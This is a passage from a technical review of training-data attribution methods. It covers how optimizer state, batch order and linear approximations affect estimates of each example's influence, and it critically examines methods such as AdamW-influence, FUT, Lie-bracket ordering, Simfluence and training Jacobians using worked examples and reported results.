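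In the first step, the second moment offsets only about 5% of the first moment's effect, but its effect fades ten times more slowly here. If m and v stayed near 1.1 and 4 and later gradients were unaffected, the first moment would eventually add 0.05 to the parameter and the second would subtract 0.0275.

Liu and Li measured these delays in a simulated system with 512 parameters and quadratic losses. When they altered one part of the optimizer state at a time, the effect peaked after about 6 steps for the parameters, 16 for the first moment and 26 for the second. In two image classifiers, raising β₁ from 0.5 to 0.99 made the accumulated response 12 to 14 times larger.

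Guo tested the effect of leaving the moments out of the calculation. A small image network was trained to classify simulated states of a magnet, and the calculation predicted how reweighting the loss would change the network's outputs over eight steps. The normalised prediction error was about 0.002 when the calculation included the full optimizer state and 0.69 when it ignored changes in the moments.

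### Scoring every example in one pass

Deng and colleagues avoid a separate forward pass for each example by extending the backward recurrence for the matrix W in data value embedding. For a model with p parameters, W has 3p columns instead of p, to account for changes in all three parts of the state. This triples the memory for W and the computation per step. Each example's embedding still has p numbers, because only the final parameters affect the test loss. Like data value embedding, the method approximates the Hessian by outer products of gradients.

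However, random projection no longer works for shrinking the matrix. AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a different number. If two parameters have second moments of 1 and 100, it divides their gradients by 1 and 10, and it can't do that after a projection has mixed the two gradients. Deng and colleagues therefore use a random mask, which keeps a fixed random subset of the parameters. For language models, they average the scores from ten masks.

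Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, measured how much accuracy the masks cost. They trained three language models for 16 AdamW updates, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.00001. They then retrained without each of 50 text sequences in turn and compared the true effects with several methods' estimates for 64 test sequences. The rank correlations were as follows, with a dash where a calculation exceeded the limits on memory or disk space:

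| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, ten masks of 512 parameters per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| AdamW-influence, ten masks of 8,192 parameters per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, no mask | 0.845 | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

The version without a mask carries each test gradient backward instead of storing W, so it can't handle all questions in a single pass. It took 1,137 seconds for the 64 test sequences on GPT-2, compared with 28 seconds for the larger masks and 1,265 for MAGIC.

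MAGIC uses the exact Hessian, yet it did no better than AdamW-influence without a mask, so the outer-product approximation seems to lose little accuracy in a run this short. The GPT-2 test is also easy, since an influence function that ignores the order of training reached 0.664.

### Fidelity under AdamW and SGD

Deng and colleagues compared AdamW-influence with data value embedding, which they call SGD-influence because it uses the same SGD formula as Hara and colleagues. They trained a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, continued training GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. The true effects came from retraining without each of 200 images or 50 text examples. All four models trained with AdamW:

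| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 1e-3 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 1e-4 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 1e-5 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| | 1e-6 | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| Convolutional network | 1e-3 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 1e-4 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 1e-5 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 1e-4 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 5e-5 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 1e-5 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6e-6 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
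| | 2e-6 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 5e-7 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every case, but the percentage gains can be misleading. The largest gain, 500%, was for the convolutional network at a learning rate of 1e-3, where the correlation rose from 0.015 to 0.090, too low for either estimate to be useful. The 75% gain for GPT-2 at 1e-5 matters much more because it turned a weak ranking into a fairly good one.

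The best results also come from runs that changed the model very little. AdamW usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The MNIST runs had 78 steps, so at a rate of 1e-6 most parameters moved by less than 0.0001 in total, and the network can hardly have learned anything. The correlation was 0.205 at 1e-3, a much more common rate for such a network. The Llama run had 64 steps but a 100-step warm-up, so its actual learning rate never rose above about two thirds of the value in the table.

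When Deng and colleagues trained the two MNIST networks with SGD instead of AdamW, the ranking of the methods reversed. At a learning rate of 1e-3, the SGD formula scored 0.707 for the fully connected network and 0.808 for the convolutional one, while AdamW-influence scored 0.047 and 0.036. The advantage of AdamW-influence under AdamW therefore comes from matching the optimizer that trained the model.

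The optimizer may also change which examples matter. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, estimated each example's average contribution by retraining on many subsets of the data, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06, although noise in the estimates could explain part of the disagreement.

### Three sources of error

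Deng and colleagues divide the error in these estimates into three kinds:

- Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that took place. The main example is using the SGD formula for a model trained with AdamW. A training log is enough to get the batches and learning rates right.
- Algorithm error comes from approximations in the method, mainly the first-order Taylor expansion.
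- System error comes from rounding and non-deterministic hardware.

Comparing the SGD and AdamW-influence estimates with the results of retraining shows how much error comes from assuming the wrong optimizer. Suppose retraining without an example raises the test loss by 0.010, while the SGD formula predicts an increase of 0.050 and AdamW-influence predicts 0.014. The errors are 0.040 and 0.004, so using the right optimizer removes 0.036 of the error.

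Retraining also gives the true change in the parameters. If the dot product of that change with the test gradient is 0.011, then 0.003 of the remaining error comes from misestimating the change, since 0.014 − 0.011 = 0.003. The last 0.001 comes from the curvature of the test loss and system error together. This procedure doesn't measure system error separately, but a small remainder does show that system error is small.

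For the fully connected network, most of the error left after correcting the optimizer came from misestimating the parameters. Deng and colleagues attribute this error to the Taylor expansion, but it must also include any error from the outer-product Hessian, which their comparison doesn't separate. The optimizer mismatch accounted for a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of training, where the Taylor expansion works best.

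### Learning rate and remaining steps

The error in the estimated parameters depends largely on the learning rate and the number of training steps left after the dropped example. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, which increases the error at each step, and these errors accumulate over the remaining steps. In both MNIST networks, the error grew with the learning rate and shrank as the dropped example's step got closer to the end of training.

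When only a few steps remained, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested, including 1e-3. Its low overall score at that rate therefore comes from the earlier part of the run. GPT-2 showed the same pattern when doubling the number of 256-token training sequences lengthened the run from 48 to 96 steps. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 1e-4, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 1e-5. All these runs had fewer than 100 steps, compared with 143,000 in the pretraining of a Pythia model, so they don't show how accurate the estimates would be over a full pretraining run.

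Liu and Li found that linear estimates had good short-range accuracy in larger models. They continued training Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, replaced the gradient of one batch, and followed the loss for up to eight steps. The estimates correctly predicted whether the largest effect would be an increase or a decrease for 65 of 72 replacements. The median rank correlation for the size of the effect was between 0.71 and 0.83 at each model size. They computed the estimates by making small numerical changes and measuring the response, so the results test the linear approximation but not the recurrence for W.

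### Predicting which estimates are poor

Measuring the error for every example would require retraining without each one, so Deng and colleagues derive a substitute from the reference run. For parameter i at step t, the size of the remainder that the linear approximation misses is roughly

ηₜ · ( ‖δθₜ‖² / √v̂ₜ,ᵢ + [Hₜδθₜ]ᵢ² / v̂ₜ,ᵢ )

The first term arises because the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move, which also happens with SGD. The second arises because AdamW squares the gradient. The full calculation carries each remainder through the later steps to the end of training. For their tests, Deng and colleagues add the remainders directly, assuming that later steps barely alter them. The calculation needs one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

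Across all 4,992 training images, the rank correlation between this proxy and the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 for both MNIST networks at learning rates of 1e-3 and 1e-4. The proxy omits constant factors, so it ranks the errors but doesn't give their size. Both of its terms also grow with the square of the estimated change, so examples with large effects tend to have large predicted errors even if their estimates are accurate in relative terms.

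### Choosing data by looking K steps ahead

Deng and colleagues apply their results to choosing data while a model trains. At each step, the program draws N candidate examples and keeps the B with the highest scores:

score(z) = ∇ℓ(θₜ, z_val)ᵀ δθₜ₊ₖ₊₁(z)

The subscript k stands for K, the number of later steps the estimate covers. δθ is the estimated parameter change from leaving out example z, so a high score means omitting it would raise the validation loss. With K = 0, the score covers only the immediate update. *OptiSelect* (2026) also scores candidates before the update, with the optimizer state frozen at the current step.

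A longer look-ahead captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more approximation error. Deng and colleagues tried look-aheads of K = 2, 5, 10 and 25 with the fully connected network on MNIST. The best value was 5 at a learning rate of 1e-2, 10 at 1e-3 and 25 at 1e-4. This fits the error analysis, since errors build up more slowly at lower learning rates. The best value at 1e-4 may be higher than 25, the longest look-ahead they tried.

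They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instructions from the Tulu 3 collection, keeping half of the candidates at each step, and measured perplexity on questions from TyDi QA, a multilingual test (lower is better). The offline methods scored the data after a complete training run and then retrained on the chosen half:

| Selection method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.15 |
| SGD formula, during training | 2.03 |
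| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.96 |
| AdamW-influence, during training, K = 2 | 1.89 |

When Deng and colleagues kept 80% of the candidates, the two versions of AdamW-influence were almost equal, at 1.94 offline and 1.93 during training. They attribute the advantage of short look-aheads to smaller errors. Another possible reason is that selection during training can adapt to the model's current state, whereas offline selection uses scores from an earlier run.

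Researchers disagree about how much data selection improves when scores are designed for the optimizer used in training. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* cites experiments with LESS, an earlier method, and concludes that SGD scores keep most of the practical benefit of scores designed for Adam. *OptiSelect* points out that the Adam scores were consistently better in the same work. Both can be true, because selection only requires scores accurate enough to put examples on the right side of a cutoff.

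Looking ahead also requires an assumption about the next K batches, which have not been selected yet. Liu and Li tested whether the present state is enough to predict later effects. In two image classifiers, they adjusted candidate changes to have equal immediate effects and followed each through 32 random continuations of training. Estimates that reused the current step's Jacobian had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.76 with the average size of the later effects. In their simulated quadratic system, which ran for 32 steps instead of 12, the correlation was −0.07.

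Guo found that the coming batches mattered much more. The task was to decide when, over eight steps, to give more weight to each of two kinds of data while keeping the total weight fixed. In the magnet experiment, about 72% of the variation in the scores came from the interaction between the current state and the coming batches. Choices based on other possible batches improved the result in only one of four training runs. When Guo fixed the next eight batches in advance, the full calculation improved the result in 60 of 72 cases. Deng and colleagues' rule can't fix its batches in advance, because it selects part of each new batch during training.

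## FUT: predicting the result of a different batch order

Predicting the result of a different batch order is harder than predicting the result of skipping a step. The new run uses the same data, so the effect of removing a batch from its old position is mostly cancelled by adding it at the new one, and the prediction has to capture the difference that remains. Yang and colleagues designed FUT to make such predictions for language models trained with Adam. The method is named after the Taylor expansions of parameter updates that it uses.

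### Swapping two adjacent steps

Suppose SGD trains on batch A and then on batch B, starting from parameters θ. Let g_A, g_B, H_A and H_B be the two batches' gradients and Hessians at θ. The update on A moves the parameters by −ηg_A, which changes B's gradient from g_B to roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) calls g_B the content term, because it would be the same without A, and −ηH_B g_A the entanglement term. To second order in the learning rate, the two possible orders end at

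A then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − ηg_B − ηg_A + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η are identical and cancel, so changing the order from A-B to B-A has the effect

η²(H_A g_B − H_B g_A)

Skipping a step has an immediate effect of ηg. Halving the learning rate halves this effect, but it cuts the effect of a swap to a quarter because a swap's effect scales with η². *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that, for smooth losses, the error of the swap formula is at most a constant times η³.

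In the quadratic three-step run, A has a gradient of −1 and a curvature of 1 at the starting point, and B has a gradient of −8 and a curvature of 4. The formula predicts that swapping A and B changes the result by 0.01 × (1 × (−8) − 4 × (−1)) = −0.04 before step C, which shrinks the change to −0.032. Training in the order B-A-C ends at 0.656 instead of 0.688, so the prediction is exact, because the losses are quadratic. With the quartic version of B, whose curvature at 0 is 12, the formula predicts a change of +0.04 before step C, and the true change is +0.034.

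### Why removals and insertions don't add up

One might try to predict a swap with the methods for skipping steps, by treating it as two removals and two insertions. Inserting a batch has the opposite sign to removing it. For the quadratic run, this gives the following estimates:

| Change | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from step 1 | 0.1 × (−1) × 0.6 × 0.8 | −0.048 |
| Insert B at step 1 | −0.1 × (−8) × 0.6 × 0.8 | +0.384 |
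| Remove B from step 2 | 0.1 × (−7.6) × 0.8 | −0.608 |
| Insert A at step 2 | −0.1 × (−0.9) × 0.8 | +0.072 |
| Total | | −0.200 |

The total is more than six times too large, even though every loss has constant curvature. The error comes from the factor of 0.6, which is B's step Jacobian. After the first step, the B-A-C run is at 0.8 and the reference run is at 0.1. The calculation multiplies this gap of 0.7 by 0.6 because the reference run used B at the second step. But the new run trains on A at that step, and A's step Jacobian is 0.9. Replacing 0.6 with 0.9 raises the total by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168, to the correct value of −0.032.

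MAGIC's exact derivatives would give the same wrong total, because they also describe small changes to a run in which every batch keeps its original position. Predicting the result of a new order requires the Hessian of each batch at its new position.

### Choosing an order with the Lie bracket

The vector H_B g_A − H_A g_B is called a Lie bracket, or commutator. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (Dherin, 2023) derives it for two successive SGD updates, to Dherin's knowledge the first use of Lie brackets in deep learning optimisation. Dherin expects the bracket to be small when both batches come from the same task, because their gradients tend to be similar, and large when the data change abruptly. This suggests that shuffling similar batches matters much less than changing the order of whole subjects or languages. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization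 Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) measures the order effect without Hessians, by taking the two steps in each order from the same starting point and comparing the endpoints.

The inner product of the swap effect with the gradient of a target loss predicts which order will give the lower loss. In *Commute Your Domains*, Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025) tested this on a small GPT-2 model learning English and Russian. From each of four checkpoints, they trained for 4,000 steps with more of one language and 4,000 with more of the other, in both orders. The inner product predicted the direction of the changes in loss at three of the four checkpoints, but its estimates of their size were poor. At step 14,000, for example, it predicted that one of the orders would raise the English loss by 0.0014, but the loss rose by 0.0168. The experiment is a hard test for a local formula, since it used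 Adam and changed thousands of steps. However, the models generally did better on whichever language they had seen more of at the end, so simply predicting a lower loss for that language would have worked about as well.

Sweeney's tests used shorter runs and many more of them. Each test compared two orders of two data sources, such as computer code and legal texts, by the loss on a third. The program calculated the bracket once, before training. Sweeney then trained Llama-3.2-1B with SGD in both orders, in 1,020 comparisons:

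| Steps on each source | Better order predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time. These tests trained only two sets of weights in the model's last layer. When Sweeney trained the same kinds of weights in the last eight layers, the accuracy was 80.9%.

The bracket can also rank many sources without calculating every pair. Because Hessians are symmetric, the inner product of H_A g_B with the target gradient equals the inner product of g_B with H_A times the target gradient, so one Hessian-vector product per source is enough to score every pair. With 85 programming languages as sources, one training step on each, and Python as the target, the resulting order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders. With three sources, Sweeney could train on all six orders, and a version of the method that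 scored each complete order found the best one in 87.5% of 200 cases.

The order of two updates also leaves a trace in the weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, took pairs of language models that had each made one SGD step on each of two sources, in opposite orders. The inner product of the bracket with the difference between the two models' weights correctly identified which model had used which order in 66 of 72 cases. The trace fades with further training.

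### How FUT follows a new order

The swap formula covers two neighbouring steps. FUT instead predicts the whole counterfactual run for any order, one step at a time. Its version for plain SGD is the easiest to follow. At step t, let g′ₜ and H′ₜ be the gradient and Hessian of the batch that the new order uses at that step, both calculated at the reference parameters θₜ. The predicted parameters θ′ then develop as

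θ′ₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − η [g′ₜ + H′ₜ(θ′ₜ − θₜ)]

The term with H′ₜ corrects the gradient for the distance between the two runs. For the order B-A-C in the quadratic example, the calculation is as follows:

| New batch | Reference θ | Predicted θ′ | Gradient at reference θ | Correction | θ′ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.82 | +1.72 | −0.08 | 0.656 |

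The prediction is exact, because each batch brings its own Hessian to its new position.

The method still assumes that each Hessian stays constant between the two runs, and reordering can move the runs far apart mid-training even if they end close together. Take the quartic B, and let B-A-C be the reference order and A-B-C the new one. When the new run reaches B, its parameter is 0.1 and the reference run's is 0.8. B's curvature is 4.32 at 0.8 but 10.83 at 0.1. FUT's formula predicts a final parameter of 0.460, but the true value is 0.629. Assuming that the order makes no difference would give 0.656, which is much closer.

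Yang and colleagues' second version, FUT++, reduces this kind of error by adding a second-order term, scaled by an adjustable constant, to account for how the curvature changes. With the constant set to the usual Taylor coefficient of ½, the prediction in this example improves to 0.601.

For Adam, FUT replaces the gradient with the whole update, Γ = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε), where m̂ and v̂ are Adam's corrected running averages:

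θ′ₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − η [Γ + (θ′ₜ − θₜ)∇Γ]

FUT again calculates Γ and its derivative ∇Γ for the new batch at the reference parameters. FUT++ adds the second derivative of Γ. Once these quantities are stored for every combination of batch and step, the program can predict the result of any new order without computing another gradient.

### Adam's running averages

Adam's running averages depend on the order of the batches, but FUT uses the averages from the reference run even when the order changes. At each step, it combines the reference averages from the previous step with the gradient of the new batch. AdamW-influence instead tracks changes in the parameters and both averages together.

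This shortcut can remove the main effect of the order. In a two-step example, the learning rate is 0.1, the first-moment decay is 0.9, and there is no division by the second moment. Batch A always has a gradient of 1 and batch B a gradient of −1. The parameter and the running average of the gradient both start at 0. In the order A-B, the average is 0.1 after the first step and −0.01 after the second, so the parameter moves to −0.01 and then to −0.009. In the order B-A, every sign reverses and the parameter ends at +0.009.

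For the order B-A, FUT predicts that B gives an average of −0.1 at the first step, which moves the parameter to +0.01. At the second step, FUT takes 0.9 × 0.1 from the reference run, where the previous batch was A, and adds 0.1 × 1 for the new batch. The total of 0.19 moves the parameter to −0.009. FUT therefore predicts that the order makes no difference.

The true difference arises because the first gradient stays in the average and acts again at the second step. Sweeney's work on optimizer memory shows that this makes the order matter in proportion to η, not just η². The terms that cancel in the swap formula no longer cancel, because earlier gradients have had more time to act. In tests that replayed the same short stretch in different orders, the variance of the results grew as η to the power 4.00 for SGD, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Halving the learning rate would therefore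 cut the typical order effect to a quarter with SGD, but only to about half with momentum or AdamW.

These effects can be large enough to mislead someone comparing datasets. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 different shuffles of each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the mixtures' average losses differed by 0.0008, while the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.0017. If only one shuffle of each had been compared, the mixture with the higher average loss would have appeared better about a third of the time.

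Momentum may also explain why the SGD bracket works poorly for AdamW. With 20 steps on each source, the bracket correctly predicted the better order in 57.1% of Sweeney's AdamW comparisons, compared with 81.5% for SGD.

If Adam's second moment and bias corrections stay roughly constant, reusing the reference averages removes the part of the order effect that is proportional to η, as in the two-step example. FUT would then be least reliable about the part that should dominate at low learning rates. But the bias corrections change a lot in the first few dozen steps and the second moment also varies, so FUT still predicts some order effect, which may be wrong.

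### Approximate curvature and compressed updates

FUT needs second derivatives for every combination of batch and step. Yang and colleagues avoid computing Hessians by taking each batch's gradients at two neighbouring reference checkpoints and, for each parameter separately, dividing the change in its gradient by the change in the parameter.

This treats every parameter as if it were the only one that had moved. For example, the loss a² + ab + b² has a curvature of 2 in each parameter. If a moves by 0.1 and b by 0.01, their gradients change by 0.21 and 0.12, so the method estimates curvatures of 2.1 and 12. The second estimate is six times too large because most of the change in b's gradient came from a. The errors can be much larger for parameters that have hardly moved. The correction is accurate if the gap between the two runs points in the same direction as the last reference step, but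 there is no particular reason to expect a reordered run to differ in that direction.

Storage is another problem. With 636 million parameters and 256 batches, storing one update for each of the 65,536 combinations would take 167 terabytes, and the derivatives would take as much again. Yang and colleagues use random projection to compress each row of a weight matrix's update to between 8 and 300 numbers. They later expand each row with a pseudoinverse, which finds the smallest vector that would have produced the compressed numbers.

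Random projection suits data value embedding, which needs only inner products. FUT needs the updates themselves, because it constructs a complete set of parameters to measure the model's loss. Expanding a random projection doesn't restore what the compression discarded. If a row of 2,048 numbers is compressed to 200 and then expanded, it keeps on average only about 10% of its squared length, or roughly a third of its length, so the recovered updates should be much too small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that projection may add noise, but they don't compare predictions made with and without projection.

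They also limit the predicted parameters to a fixed range to prevent extreme values, with a limit between 0.3 and 1.1. If they chose this limit to match the results of retraining, the predictions would look more accurate than they would be for an untested order.

### Accuracy for random orders

Yang and colleagues tested FUT on a language model with 636 million parameters, based on the LLaMA architecture. They trained it for one epoch on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia text, divided into 8 to 256 batches. For each number of batches, they retrained the model with each of ten random batch orders and compared the true perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) with FUT's prediction.

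They compared the errors with those of a baseline that knew the best and worst of the ten true results and guessed at random between them:

| Batches | Baseline error | FUT error | FUT++ error | Reduction, FUT | Reduction, FUT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0205 | 0.0165 | 0.0085 | 20% | 59% |
| 16 | 0.0917 | 0.0649 | 0.0703 | 29% | 23% |
| 32 | 0.0373 | 0.0290 | 0.0193 | 22% | 48% |
| 64 | 0.0644 | 0.0445 | 0.0319 | 31% | 50% |
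| 128 | 0.0575 | 0.0372 | 0.0284 | 35% | 51% |
| 256 | 0.0471 | 0.0205 | 0.0368 | 56% | 22% |

Both versions beat the baseline in every row, but the baseline guesses at random, which adds avoidable error. If ten results are evenly spaced, always guessing the middle of the range has an average error 21% lower than guessing at random, or 25% lower with a very large number of results. The advantage is larger if the results cluster near the middle. FUT's error reductions with 8 and 32 batches, and FUT++'s with 16 and 256, are no larger than one would expect from predicting the same perplexity for every order.

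The other reductions, of up to 59%, are harder to explain this way. But someone choosing an order needs to know whether a method can distinguish good orders from bad ones, and an average error doesn't show that. The table gives no rank correlation, and ten orders per row would be a small sample for one. It also isn't clear which version to prefer, because FUT++ did better in four rows but had a much larger error than FUT with 256 batches, the longest run.

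Yang and colleagues also tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with 8 and 16 batches, and both versions again beat the random baseline. In another test, they predicted the perplexity after each batch rather than only at the end. The predictions followed the general trend but sometimes stayed flat for several steps while the true perplexity changed.

The perplexities are surprisingly low, mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. A perplexity of 1.37 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 73%. Models of this size normally do far worse on Wikipedia text, even after much longer training, and this one was trained for at most 256 updates. Including padding or other trivially predictable tokens in the average could produce such values. The comparisons between orders could still be valid, but the size of the differences is hard to interpret.

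### The cost of preparing for every order

FUT has to prepare for any batch appearing at any step. With T batches, this takes T² gradient computations. A training run takes T gradient computations, so the preparation takes as many as T complete runs.

Yang and colleagues report that FUT was up to 132.6 times faster than retraining when they compared as many as 1,000 orders. By their own count of gradients, a speedup of that size is possible only for very short runs. Even if following each order took no time at all, the speedup for 1,000 orders would be about 1,000/T:

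| Batches | Gradients to prepare | Equivalent training runs | Speedup for 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 125 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 64 | 16 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 256 | 4 |

By the same count, retraining on ten orders of 256 batches would take less than a twentieth of the computation that FUT needs. Predicting a single new order doesn't require the full preparation, but it still requires gradients at two checkpoints for almost every batch, which is about twice as many gradients as retraining. For a run as long as Pythia's 143,000 steps, preparing for every order would take as much computation as 143,000 training runs. One could group the steps into larger blocks, but each block would then change the parameters a lot, and the Taylor expansion would have to cover that change in one step.

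### Searching for a better order

After this preparation, FUT can score many orders quickly. Yang and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for the order with the lowest predicted validation perplexity. The algorithm starts with a few random orders and discards the worse half. It then creates new orders by combining stretches of two remaining orders, occasionally swaps two batches within an order, and repeats.

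They trained the model on the orders it found, on a random order and on orders from three common rules. One rule sorted batches by length, another by their perplexity under a reference model, and the third by the difference in perplexity between a large and a small model. The true perplexities were as follows:

| Batches | Random order | Best of the three rules | FUT search | FUT++ search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
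| 8 | 1.4414 | 1.4006 | 1.3996 | 1.3998 |
| 16 | 1.4599 | 1.4531 | 1.4536 | 1.4523 |
| 32 | 1.4109 | 1.3933 | 1.3909 | 1.3881 |
| 64 | 1.4248 | 1.4027 | 1.3785 | 1.3804 |
| 128 | 1.3838 | 1.3697 | 1.3412 | 1.3619 |
| 256 | 1.3696 | 1.3645 | 1.3378 | 1.3178 |

With 8 or 16 batches, the search barely improved on the best rule. The gains were larger in longer runs, and with 256 batches the FUT++ order reached 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order. These results are better evidence than the error table that FUT is useful, because the search had to find good orders, not just predict the results of typical ones.

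However, the improvement of 0.052 is modest compared with the differences between random orders. Guessing at random within a range gives an average error of a quarter to a half of the range's width. The baseline's error with 256 batches was 0.047, so the range across the ten random orders in that test must have been roughly 0.09 to 0.19 wide. Training on all ten and keeping the best might therefore have done as well as the search, but the published results don't include that comparison.

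Using FUT for the search may not have saved computation. In the largest search that Yang and colleagues list, the algorithm keeps 16 orders at a time for 16 generations and replaces half of them each generation, so it tries about 140 different orders. Retraining on every order would take about 140 runs and give exact results, while FUT's preparation for 256 batches takes the equivalent of 256 runs.

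### How position affects memorisation

Yang and colleagues also used FUT to study how a batch's position in training affects how well the model memorises it. They divided training into eight batches, put each batch in each of the eight positions, and shuffled the rest several times. For every combination, they predicted the final model's average perplexity on the batch. They then retrained the model to map the true values.

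In both the predicted and the true maps, the model remembered later batches better. On new text, batches that resembled the test data also helped more when they came near the end, while the position of dissimilar batches had little consistent effect.

FUT's maps looked much like the one from retraining, so it can reproduce the broad effect of recency. This pattern is easy to reproduce, since it also appeared in Rukhovich and colleagues' bilingual models and follows from later updates overwriting earlier ones. A harder test would be to predict which batches depart from the pattern.

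### Simfluence: learning from past runs

Another approach is to learn the effects of order from previous training runs, without using gradients or Hessians. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, fit a simple model that predicts the loss on one test example after each training step:

new loss = α × old loss + β

Each training example contributes a fixed amount to α and to β whenever it appears in a batch. One can simulate a new order in milliseconds by starting from the initial loss and applying the formula for each batch in turn.

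Combining multiplication and addition allows the order to matter. Suppose one example halves the loss and another reduces it by 10. Starting from 100, halving first gives 50 and then 40, while subtracting first gives 90 and then 45. If both examples halved the loss, it would go from 100 to 50 to 25 in either order, although the second example would appear less helpful than the first.

Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models 32 times for each task and method, each time on a different random selection and order of examples. They used 20 runs to fit the simulator, two to choose a setting and ten to test the simulator. When they trained only a small set of added parameters on a task about plausible causes and effects, the rank correlation between predicted and true final losses was 0.886, compared with 0.448 for TracIn. When they trained the whole model, the correlations ranged from 0.383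 to 0.813 across the tasks and models.

These correlations measure how well the simulator ranks test examples by their final loss within one run. Some test examples may be harder than others in every run, so a high correlation doesn't show that the simulator can rank different orders of the same data. The test runs also differed in which examples they used, so these results, like FUT's, don't isolate the effect of order.

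Simfluence requires repeated training runs and a separate simulator for each test example, and it can't simulate a training example that none of those runs used. But unlike FUT, it doesn't need the model's parameters, and its data requirements grow linearly with the number of training examples, whereas FUT's preparation grows with the square of the number of batches. Simfluence also assumes that an example has the same α and β whenever it appears, so it can't represent an example that helps early in training and harms later, except through changes in the loss itself.

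## How large a change and how many steps the linear estimate can handle

Almost all the methods so far assume that the final parameters respond linearly to a small change in training. Two experiments show when this holds. The first measured how a very small network responds to changes in every direction, and the second calculated MAGIC's derivatives through a language model's entire training run.

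### The training Jacobian of a small network

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, computed the full Jacobian product for a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 4,810 parameters. They trained it with SGD and momentum on small images of handwritten digits for 25 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero. The product, which they call the "training Jacobian", contains the derivative of every final parameter with respect to every initial one, so it predicts how any small change to the initial parameters would change the final ones.

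The calculation amounts to one pass of forward accumulation for each parameter. The resulting matrix has 23 million entries and takes about 93 MB, but its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. For LeNet-5, an image network with 61,706 parameters, the matrix had 3.8 billion entries, and computing its singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days.

The singular values describe how much training stretches or shrinks a change. Each belongs to a pair of directions, v at the start of training and u at the end. To a linear approximation, a change of size λ along v becomes a change of size λσ along u, where σ is the singular value. Belrose and Scherlis found three groups, with no sharp boundaries between them:

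| Group | Approximate number | Singular values | What training does to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 500 | Above 1, some by orders of magnitude | Magnifies it |
| Bulk | 3,000 | Very close to 1 | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Stable | 750 | Below 1 | Partly cancels it |

Along the bulk directions, u and v are nearly identical, so a change keeps its direction as well as its size. The simplest case would be a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image. The weight's gradient is always zero, so training never moves it. The chaotic directions exist because the loss is not convex. On a convex loss, gradient descent with a stable learning rate can't magnify a change.

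Moving the trained weights along a bulk direction had almost no effect on the network's predictions for test digits. On images of random noise, it had about as much effect as moving them along other directions. A change can therefore last to the end of training without affecting the test loss, which may partly explain why Speck and Shepard found large differences in GPT-2's weights but not in its loss.

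### How far the response stays linear

Belrose and Scherlis tested the linear approximation by changing the initial parameters along a singular direction, by amounts λ from 0.001 to 1,000, and retraining the network each time. If training were exactly linear, the final parameters would move only along the corresponding left singular vector u, by λσ, where σ is the singular value.

Along a typical bulk direction, the response matched the linear prediction almost perfectly up to a change of size 1,000. Along the direction with the largest singular value, the response stopped being linear at a change between 0.1 and 1. It also spread into other directions as the change grew from 0.001 to 0.1, and once the change exceeded 1, more of the response lay outside the predicted direction than along it.

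If the initial weights had a variance of one over the number of inputs, a common choice, the whole parameter vector would have a length of about 8.6. The linear approximation would then have failed along the most sensitive direction for a change of between 1% and 12% of that length, but held along the bulk direction for a change more than 100 times as long as the vector.

The linear approximation works well along bulk directions, but this is of limited use for predicting the effect of skipped steps because training moves the parameters very little along them. Belrose and Scherlis found that a network restricted to bulk directions could not learn unless it could move along about 4,000 of the 4,810 directions. A skipped update must therefore lie mostly in the chaotic and stable directions, where changes affect predictions more. The approximation also fails sooner there, at least in the most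 sensitive direction.

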